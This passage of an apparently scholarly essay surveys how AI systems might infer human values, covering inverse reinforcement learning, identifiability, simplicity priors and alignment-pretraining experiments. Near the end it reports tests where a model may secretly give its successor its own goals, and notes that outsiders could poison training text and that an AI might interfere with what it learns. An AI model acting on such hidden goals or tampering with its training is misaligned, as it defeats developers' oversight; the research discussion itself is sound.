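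Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a prior concentrated near zero. For adventure games, they use a prior that relates the rewards of neighbouring situations, since it no longer matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure. They also prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm, which doesn't explicitly use a prior, gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under one of these near-zero priors.

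In tests on random problems with 10 to 1000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than the older algorithm, even though the simulated experts were somewhat suboptimal. The true rewards came from a bell-shaped distribution but the method used a uniform prior, so its prior was mildly wrong. This evidently did not ruin the results, as expected from the favourable calculation.

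### What a complete record of behaviour leaves open

Replacing perfect choices with slightly random ones rules out the zero function, but many other reward functions survive. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person who mixes their actions in a particular way, choosing better ones more often. They assume that the observer knows the person's exact probability of taking each action in each state. The reward function must then have the form:

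r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that could come next)

The first term comes from the observed policy π, where λ measures how random the person's choices are. The discount factor γ is the weight the person gives to a reward one step later. The function v measures how good it is to be in each state, and it can be any function of the state.

With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 of the reward function's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

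Suppose a woman walks home through a park, and γ is 0.9. One reward function values only getting home. Another also adds 4.5 for entering the park and subtracts 5 for leaving it. It subtracts 0.5 for each step she lingers, so she can't avoid the penalty by staying. When she enters, the loss of 5 is one step away and counts as 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, which cancels the gain. She would take the same route under both functions, so we can't tell from her route whether she likes the park.

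Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching the same person act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the park example, suppose the woman became more impatient and γ fell to 0.5. Under the second function, entering the park would be worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5, or 2, so she should go out of her way to do it. If she doesn't, the observer can reject that function, even though the earlier evidence fit both functions equally well.

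An observer can't change how impatient people are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead considers two experts who have the same reward function but different discount factors and environments. The assumption of a shared reward function is doubtful for human values, since surveys find that people rank their values differently.

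The recovery also requires the observer to know λ. Doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so a person who cares a great deal but chooses erratically looks exactly like one who cares half as much and chooses more carefully. An agent that averages several reward functions therefore can't get the common unit it needs from behaviour alone.

Some ambiguities are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines data as sufficient for a task if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also give the same result in the task. An AI that plans the woman's route with her own discount factor can use either function, because both lead to the same walk. But a less patient AI that adopted the second function would keep steering her into the park.

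Skalse and colleagues also allow for changes in the reward for impossible transitions, which are moves between states that cannot happen in the environment. These rewards can take any value without affecting behaviour, because nobody can make the moves. But a powerful AI might make some of them possible. No city has ever been able to cover every lake in the world with plastic bags, so its past choices do not directly show how bad that would be. The agent has to extrapolate from other choices, and its prior determines which extrapolations are plausible.

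### Separating what people want from their mistakes

These methods treat mistakes as random, but forgetting, temptation and false beliefs cause systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an agent can learn about someone's values without knowing how rational that person is.

They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns values into behaviour. A pair is compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from the reward function. They also assume that the agent already knows the complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. More observation therefore can't help, and neither can asking the person, since their answers are part of the policy.

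The likelihood of a policy given a reward function R now depends on the planner p:

P(policy | R) = Σ_p P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), the agent cannot calculate the likelihood. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Suppose a commuter takes her umbrella on wet mornings, unless she is late, and leaves it at home on dry ones. The table lists five compatible pairs and what someone who believed each one would do to help her.

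| Planner | Reward function | Help on a wet morning when she is late |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but forgets things when late | Staying dry, less a small cost for carrying an umbrella | Hand her the umbrella |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Let her go without it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Hand her the umbrella, but take it away on other wet mornings |
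| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| The reverse of the sensible planner | Getting wet, plus a small bonus for carrying an umbrella | Hide the umbrella |

All five pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but most people would choose the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate because they fit the policy without explaining it.

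Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses the indifferent planner, which outputs the same policy for every reward function. If the commuter's planner always outputs "leave, take, leave" for the three kinds of morning, it fits what she does whatever she wants, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

An agent might try to play safe by choosing a policy that is tolerable under all the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that such a policy can at best halve the worst possible loss. To see why, suppose policies score between −1 and 1 under some reward function. Each policy's score changes sign under the reverse of that function. A policy that scores 0.4 under the original falls short of the best by 0.6, but it scores −0.4 under the reverse and falls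 short by 1.4. The best compromise scores 0 under both and falls short by 1, half the maximum of 2.

An AI has to choose a pair if it is meant to help the commuter do better than she does now, or to act for her in situations she has never faced. It would not need to choose if it only imitated her, since all the pairs predict the same actions.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

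When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A simplicity prior formalises this preference. It typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. The length of that program is called the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. A 20-bit difference in length then changes the relative probability of two hypotheses as much as the 20 observations do in the favourable case.

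Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that such a prior doesn't reject the strange pairs in the table. A program that contains any compatible pair can produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

Turning the policy into a degenerate pair is also easy. For the greedy pair, the program needs a line that returns 1 if an action is what the policy would do and 0 otherwise, and a line that searches for the action with the highest reward. For the indifferent pair, it needs an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the policy, which gives:

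length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of the simplest compatible pair + c

Here c is a constant that covers the extra instructions. It stays the same however complicated the person is.

The reverse of the sensible pair is even easier to construct. Negating both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. A simplicity prior therefore barely distinguishes between "she wants to stay dry" and "she wants to get wet and is systematically bad at it".

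"Almost" could still allow a large difference in probability. If c were 20 bits, the simplest pair could be a million times as probable as a degenerate one, and the right answer might still be much more probable than the degenerate ones. But the theorem doesn't show that the reasonable pair is the simplest. If the reasonable pair is 1000 bits longer than the greedy pair, the prior odds are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against it. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so the agent's observations never change these odds, which would have to double in the reasonable pair's favour 1000 times to become even.

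Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that describing human mistakes takes a great deal of detail. In an anchoring experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A full description would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair needs none of this detail, because it treats every purchase as exactly what the person wanted.

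They also argue that behaviour doesn't determine which actions count as mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other choice. A particular division of behaviour into values and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it, which takes extra bits to specify.

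This argument is weaker for an agent that averages over hypotheses. Disagreement among sensible observers splits the probability among many reasonable pairs without reducing their total, as with the ten wordings of the injustice note. The more serious problem is specifying what makes any of these pairs reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality. They acknowledge that this isn't proof. It seems to be the weakest of their arguments, because a short program can be extremely hard to find.

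Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs does not disadvantage the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, would still let one explain the commuter's dry mornings with the indifferent pair and her wet mornings with the greedy pair, adjusting the split until the planner and the reward function were about equally long.

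### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. A simplicity prior in that language would immediately give the right answer about the commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or searching for a maximum, have short programs. But they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

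For ordinary predictions, the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. If that code takes 300 bits, it can halve the truth's prior odds 300 times, and a few hundred good observations will make up for it. But if two hypotheses predict the same observations, no amount of evidence will remove the disadvantage. Even the code for reversing a sign can create one. In a language whose built-in search looks for the lowest number instead of the highest, "she wants to stay dry" may be the hypothesis that needs the extra symbols.

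A badly chosen language can also stop an agent from looking for evidence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its environment using a simplicity prior. Some languages make AIXI give a high probability to the hypothesis that departing from an arbitrary policy would permanently end all reward. AIXI then keeps to the policy and never makes the observation that would refute the hypothesis, even though its prior for the truth is above zero.

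### What a designer could assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring values is impossible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. A designer could try to find these assumptions and give them to the agent.

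One option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong poker hand against Bob. She calls his bet, so the players compare cards. She might want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that her decision used her estimate from the cards and required a probability of winning above one half, the money explanation would be much better. This assumes that the observer can identify which process in her brain is that estimate. Brain processes aren't labeled, and even a label in a computer program might be misleading.

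Evans and colleagues instead give the agent a list of possible biases and let it learn from a person's choices which ones apply. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that. A person who discounts this way makes plans and later abandons them, like the investor who backed out once the loss became immediate.

In one experiment, a simulated person eats at a doughnut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person takes a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop, as they might if they expected to be tempted. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, although counting meals would suggest a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human participants, 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 percentage points) agreed that the person preferred the café. That is too close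 to an even split to show that people share the model's judgement, but it does show that many of them don't simply count meals.

After 120 participants saw evidence that the person preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation both for stopping at the doughnut shop and for taking the longer route. Other participants, who saw no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed. The model ranked the same three explanations highest.

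The method works by excluding most planners. A person in the model can be impatient, misinformed or erratic, but can't consistently do the opposite of what they want, so the reversed pair has a prior of zero. That is sensible if the exclusion is right. But if the list omits a bias that people have, the model has to treat its effects as noise or as a preference. The 0.59 figure also depends on the prior for noise, and rises if the designers consider highly erratic behaviour less likely. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, and named finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

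False beliefs are easier to separate from values if people are otherwise consistent. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and has to choose between two short paths. She prefers the one that goes left because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. An observer who assumed that she knew the layout would conclude that she values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy add the reward along each path to the value she expects after it ends, and estimate the two separately, so her mistake affects the expected value but not the reward function. They prove that this works if a reward function can represent her preferences and she ranks the paths by how she imagines the future continuing from each. The proof therefore doesn't cover people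 who choose a path they know to be worse.

People can also be wrong about their own tastes and improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, for example by trying different genres of film before settling on thrillers. Their weaker assumption is that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which option is best, and can do nearly as well as the person by simply predicting that the person's last choice was the best. But the observer can't learn the values of the other options. Someone who always watches thrillers might hate everything else, or might like every genre equally.

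Abdel Sadek and colleagues can prove more by assuming that the person comes to choose better options more often, in proportions that reflect how much better they are. If someone watches 800 thrillers and 200 comedies, the estimated difference in value is ln(800/200)/β, or about 1.39/β, where β measures how strongly values affect choices. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero, as long as no option becomes vanishingly rare. This guarantee covers people who start out ignorant of their own values, but the observer must know β, and the person must eventually get those values right. The guarantee is also much looser for options that people seldom choose. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

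The same approach applied to the three meals would favour doughnuts by ln(2)/β, while Evans and colleagues' model favours the café. More meals of the same kind would make both results more certain without resolving the disagreement, because the methods rest on different assumptions about temptation.

A designer could also measure simplicity in a language closer to the one people use, by calculating a description's length from the probability a language model gives it. A description with a probability of one in a million would be about 20 bits long. "She wanted to stay dry but forgot her umbrella in the rush" would probably be short by this measure, since people often explain each other's behaviour this way. "She longs to be soaked and always does the opposite of what she longs for" would be much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's inequality could still hold, but only with a larger c, because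 the strange planners take longer to describe when lengths are based on human texts. The larger c could allow the reasonable pair to have the shorter description.

This replaces an explicit list of biases with the assumption that writers are generally right about why people act as they do. They are surely right about umbrellas, but they have been less reliable about people unlike themselves. An agent that learned about human motives mostly from Victorian novels might treat a woman's ambition as a passing weakness and her obedience as what she truly wanted. Watching her for longer would not correct the mistake, because this reading and its opposite could both fit everything she did.

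## Can a prior that favours human-like values be chosen on purpose?

An AI that takes its prior from human writing will share people's blind spots. Its designers could instead influence the prior by telling the AI what they believe about good values, having it treat their instructions as clues, or pointing it towards other minds whose values they hope to share. Each approach requires the designers to know something about human values beforehand, and critics object that they would need to know too much.

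### The programmers' best guesses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI with the final goal of bringing about some property F. At first the AI has little information about F, except that its programmers are probably trying to tell it something about F when they talk about "friendliness". In Bostrom's account, the programmers can supply "programmer affirmations", hypotheses about F that start with a high probability, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly.

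A programmer's affirmation can turn out to be wrong, so the AI shouldn't give it a probability of 1. At 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1, and seven independent observations that each favour the opposite view by 2 to 1 would make the affirmation less likely than not. The programmers can therefore guide the AI while it knows little, and later evidence can still correct their mistakes.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to work out what the programmers meant, even if they made a typing error. For example, a programmer might leave the "un" out of "unfriendly" and type "misleading the programmers is friendly". If the AI considers programmers a million times more likely to object to being misled than to welcome it, and expects a slip like this once in a thousand sentences (both figures are invented), the odds are still 1000 to 1 that the sentence is a mistake. But the million-to-one ratio comes from what the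 AI already knows about people, so affirmations can refine a prior based on texts and behaviour but can't replace it.

Bostrom adds that a rational AI will keep believing the affirmations at least as long as it trusts the programmers' judgement more than its own. A much more intelligent AI may come to trust its own judgement more, and the affirmations would then lose their influence just as the AI became most powerful. This loss of influence would be dangerous if the AI were only more confident about F, but welcome if it understood F better by then.

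### Treating an instruction as a clue

Designers usually give a system a goal instead of listing hypotheses about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat even an explicit reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

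The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment)

Here β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot combines this likelihood with its prior over true reward functions. The environment Alice had in mind contained no lava, so the score her function gave to lava could not affect behaviour there. Her function is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava remain the same as in its prior.

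Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's silence about lava doesn't support that kind of inference, because she never considered lava. Whoever wrote the injustice note may likewise never have considered an empty world.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held in a harder version where the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the robots did much worse when Alice defined her reward using a program that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

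These robots avoided lava because they judged each route by the worst of the plausible reward functions. If they had maximised expected reward, they would have acted on the average of those functions. For example, if the true score for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, so the robot has no reason to go around. Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid the lava, but the researchers acknowledge that it would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

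A prior based on human texts could distinguish the lava from the gold. For example, it might give lava a 0.90 probability of scoring −10, a 0.09 probability of scoring 0 and a 0.01 probability of scoring 10, and reverse these probabilities for gold. The expected reward would be −8.9 for lava and 8.9 for gold, so a robot that simply maximised expected reward would avoid the lava and collect the gold.

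The researchers did not try such a prior, but they say their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward function. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes a prior over the true reward is available. The method helps an agent interpret what a designer wrote, but somebody still has to supply the prior.

### Borrowing values from other superintelligences

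In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Bostrom suggests a more desperate approach, named after a long pass in American football that has little chance of success. If designers can't specify human values in time, they might build an AI that follows the lead of superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, some of which might have values close enough to ours. The AI wouldn't need to contact them, because it would act on its best estimate of what they want.

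In the first version of the idea, the AI copies whatever physical structures the other superintelligences build. To make a good approximate copy, it would need a human sense of similarity, because by a crude physical measure, a large person may be closer to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small person. Another version avoids this problem by having the AI imagine an alien superintelligence receiving a message that describes the AI's situation and asks for a program to run. The AI then runs the program it thinks the alien would send.

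A typical alien might not care about people, so Bostrom proposes filters that select the more promising ones. As an illustration, which he doesn't endorse, designers might think that superintelligences descended from something like an emulated brain are more likely to be friendly than those produced by genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by trial and error. Suppose 1 per cent of superintelligences are friendly, and brain-like origins are 20 times as common among the friendly ones as among the rest. Selecting for those origins would raise the friendly share to about 17 per cent.

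Using such a filter means choosing a reference class of minds instead of texts. Nobody has observed any of these minds, as people have observed charities and companies, so the factor of 20 could only be a guess. A filter for "human-friendly values" would select exactly the right minds, but Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to program. Designers would have to use a simpler property that tends to go with friendliness.

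A filter can easily fail, as his own example shows. In the newest version of the idea, our AI lets other superintelligences influence its actions in exchange for making a "cookie", his name for a small object that takes few resources to make. The two sides can't communicate, so each acts on its prediction of what the other would do, an arrangement known as acausal trade. Designers might define the cookie as a data file of the human genome, so that only superintelligences from human-like civilisations would know how to make it.

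But in a small universe, probably nobody else has our genome, so the filter would exclude everyone. In a universe large enough for others to have it, the filter would exclude hardly anyone, because so many civilisations would be using their own genomes as cookies that an alien could make almost any genome and expect some AI to want it.

### Do the designers need the answer first?

One objection to all these proposals is that they are circular. To write good affirmations, programmers must already know what is friendly, and to choose a good filter, they must know which origins produce good values. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on an alternative to one of Yudkowsky's later proposals, argues that AIs can't converge on human values without at least a definition of "human values".

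The objection is too strong if it means that designers must know the values in full, because they only need to know where to find evidence of them. A designer can use a survey to set a high prior for honesty without having a theory of ethics, just as a doctor can take a base rate from hospital records without knowing which patients are ill.

However, later tests can show the doctor who had the disease, whereas no comparable test shows whether a survey measured what people value. Designers need a normative assumption that the evidence can't supply, so the objection succeeds here.

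### How rough can a prior be?

The usual reply is that a prior can be much less precise than a final goal, because evidence will correct it. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with enough data would reach much the same conclusions from a wide range of priors. The important thing is to avoid a prior so extreme that the AI can never learn some vital truth.

One way to avoid this is to average several priors, which Bostrom calls a mixture prior. If a designer can't choose between ten priors and weights them equally, every hypothesis keeps at least a tenth of the highest probability that any of the ten gives it. Even if the other nine give the true hypothesis zero probability, four observations that are each twice as likely under it as under its rivals would more than make up for the tenfold reduction. By contrast, an agent whose final goal contains a mistake has no reason to look for evidence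 against that goal.

The reply works only when rival hypotheses make different predictions, as they do when the question is whether an author cares more about injustice or about shareholders. The possible scores for lava make the same predictions, as do the commuter's possible reasons for taking her umbrella, so the choice between them depends on the prior, which has to be about as accurate as a final goal would have to be. A rough prior over values may therefore be good enough, but usually only if the designers have a much more accurate prior over planners.

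Bostrom extends the argument from priors to goals. He points out that limited resources could satisfy many human values almost completely, so a superintelligence may only need to give them some weight. In his example, a paperclip maximiser controls 100 billion galaxies and cares slightly about how many aliens make cookies. By his formula, it would give up 100 million galaxies to persuade 1 per cent of the aliens to make cookies.

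Suppose the aliens capture only 1 per cent of that gain, only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values have only 1 per cent of the influence on what they do. People would still get 100 galaxies. (Bostrom says a thousand, but he appears to have overestimated the initial payment by a factor of ten.)

A small probability in a prior could have a similar effect to a weight written into the goal. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that its goal is to make paperclips and 1 per cent sure that it is to look after people, with both goals scored from 0 to 1. If a thousand galaxies would satisfy the second goal completely, the agent should set them aside, because doing so adds 0.01 to its expected score and lowers the expected score from paperclips by only about 0.00000001. But if the agent later learns that its goal is to make paperclips, the 1 per cent disappears, along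 with its reason to spare the galaxies, whereas a weight written into the goal would remain.

Bostrom warns designers not to include values in a goal that are evil or hostile to people, though he thinks adding values that are at worst neutral risks little more than some waste. To follow this advice, designers must be able to tell which values are evil or hostile, and what most people believe may not be a safe guide.

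### Common values that are not good ones

Petersen's later paper on value learning lists the ethical question of which values to teach as one of the approach's three philosophical problems. Bostrom's book gives several reasons to doubt that a designer could avoid this question by teaching whatever values people have. Medieval Europeans considered it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner being tortured to death, sixteenth-century Parisians enjoyed burning cats, and law and moral custom in the American South fully supported slavery until about 150 years ago.

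An agent that counted texts from the South in 1850 would have found plenty of support for slavery. It would have found far fewer texts by enslaved people, because several states had made it illegal to teach them to write. Even if the count had represented everyone equally, a view held by 2 per cent of the population would have a prior probability of 0.02, whether or not it was right.

If the criterion was what most free Southerners valued, further evidence would only have made the agent more certain, correctly, that they approved of slavery. An agent that takes people's values as its criterion can use evidence to correct its mistakes about what they value, but not mistakes in the values themselves.

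Less shocking values can also be unsuitable for a powerful agent. In Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, people ranked benevolence towards those close to them above concern for everyone. It is normal for parents to favour their own children, but an agent that acts for everybody can't favour each person's children over everyone else's. A prior based on historical conduct would also reflect a great deal of conquest.

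Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, conclude that machines should be ethically superhuman and aim for "the moral high ground", not the lower standards many of us sometimes live by. But people may not be good judges of what is right. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have reason to distrust our moral beliefs because natural selection shaped them to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think these arguments make it difficult even to state what alignment should achieve. They favour a parliamentary approach, which in moral philosophy usually means letting representatives of rival moral views bargain or vote.

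### What people would want if they knew more

Another response is to aim for idealised values instead of actual ones. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought further and were more like the people they wish they were. An AI following it would act only where these wishes agree and it can predict them with some confidence. It would need less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to steer the world towards one. In the case of slavery, the hope is that its supporters would have changed their minds if they had known more and reflected properly.

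Bostrom responds to the worry that nobody can know what idealised people would want. He guesses that they would more plausibly want future people to live rich and happy lives than want everyone to sit on stools in a dark room, in pain. This guess is the same kind of judgement as the one about plastic bags and lakes, but it concerns wishes that people might not have yet, so counting existing statements is a less reliable way to make it more precise.

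A designer might get closer by taking changes of mind into account, for example by having the prior give more weight to views that people tend to adopt after meeting those affected and less to views they tend to abandon. But people also change their minds because of propaganda, and they may describe this as finally seeing the truth. The designer would need another normative assumption to decide which changes count as reflection.

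A superintelligence might make better moral judgements anyway, but being good at moral reasoning doesn't make an agent care about the results, any more than understanding its designers' intentions does. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung describes the intuition that a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists and intellectuals supported Nazi Germany, although Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

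### Could learning a goal lead to ethics?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to explain where moral motivation could come from. It is puzzling how an agent could learn a final goal, and his answer is that the agent can judge the goal by coherence, meaning how well its beliefs and aims fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

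Even the goal "maximise paperclips" leaves a lot to work out. Staples might count, and so might clips only 20 nanometres long. A clip might not count if it could never hold paper because the AI had turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Petersen thinks an AI would settle such questions by looking for an answer that fits everything else it believes and wants.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen regards this as clearly incoherent.

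Software can copy itself, so an AI may see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. Petersen adds that there is no sharp line between the AI and its designers either, so it should treat their purposes as relevant to its own. The designers of a paperclip-making AI, for example, presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Because the designers' purposes are connected to other people's, the AI ends up looking for a coherent set of goals across everyone, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

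If this is right, the choice of prior matters much less, because agents with different first guesses would all move towards ethics. But Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. His argument has roughly six steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent for the whole argument to reach 30 per cent, so he could be quite confident in each step and still give this estimate.

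The step from descendants back to designers is probably the weakest. A woman who understands exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor can still become a musician without being incoherent. Petersen also concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. The argument also doesn't cover an AI with a goal so simple that the AI has nothing to learn, such as making as many paperclips as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

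Bostrom's agent with the envelope has something to learn, but its criterion limits what coherence can do. Coherence might help it interpret the word "unnecessary" in the injustice note. But if the note clearly said to cover the lakes with bags, the agent would have no reason to look for a more ethical goal.

### Changing a model's expectations with extra text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to an experiment on choosing a prior. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly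 in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents per question in each version. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

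| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked well even on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. On the article questions, they reduced the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight, as much as three observations that each halve the odds. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They made no difference to the textbook questions, and the 51 per cent rate of misaligned choices is close to the 50 per cent expected from a model that chose at random.

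The difference remained after later training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples made misaligned choices on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

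After the later training, the model that had seen bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. So a designer can't predict the final result just by counting good and bad examples.

These researchers use "alignment prior" to mean the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when playing a given character. This is an expectation about how an AI will act, whereas a value learner needs an expectation about what people value. A model could reliably choose to accept being shut down without being able to predict whether people rank honesty above wealth. Questions with only two answers also can't show how the model would trade one value against several others, or what it would do without a list of options. Anyone else who could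 add text to the training data could also use the same method for worse purposes.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 3000 synthetic documents that associated compassion for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI. This model scored 77 per cent on 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on compassionate answers to users' questions. It also became more compassionate towards people.

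The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model was trained on 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the second on only about 0.19 million. A single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both wrote the documents and marked the answers, so it may have given higher marks to answers that discuss animals the way it does.

The advantage disappeared after training on 5000 unrelated examples of following instructions, whereas the result from Tice and colleagues survived two million conversations. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues added about a thousand times as much text and mixed it in throughout the base model's training, but neither experiment tested this explanation. It isn't yet safe to assume that a value added this way will last.

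Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose concern for animals partly because AI developers have paid so little attention to it. They were deliberately moving the model away from what people ordinarily write. If a value learner is meant to learn what people value today, documents like these could bias its prior toward overestimating how much most people care about animals. If it is meant to learn what people would value on reflection, the same documents might make its prior more accurate, but only if reflection would make people care more about animals.

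## Who or what could manipulate the prior?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh controlled the training of the model that learned from their documents about animals. Outsiders can only publish text and hope that a developer trains on it, but some have good reasons to try. A company might gain a great deal if a powerful AI came to believe that humanity cares mainly about returns to shareholders. An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may also have a reason to interfere with what it learns.

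### People who change the texts

In the invented table of charity mission statements, 300 out of 1000 were about injustice and none mentioned the lakes. If someone publishes another 300 statements for charities that cover lakes with bags, each goal will account for 300 out of 1300 statements, or about 23 per cent. Among a million genuine statements, the same 300 would make up only 0.03 per cent.

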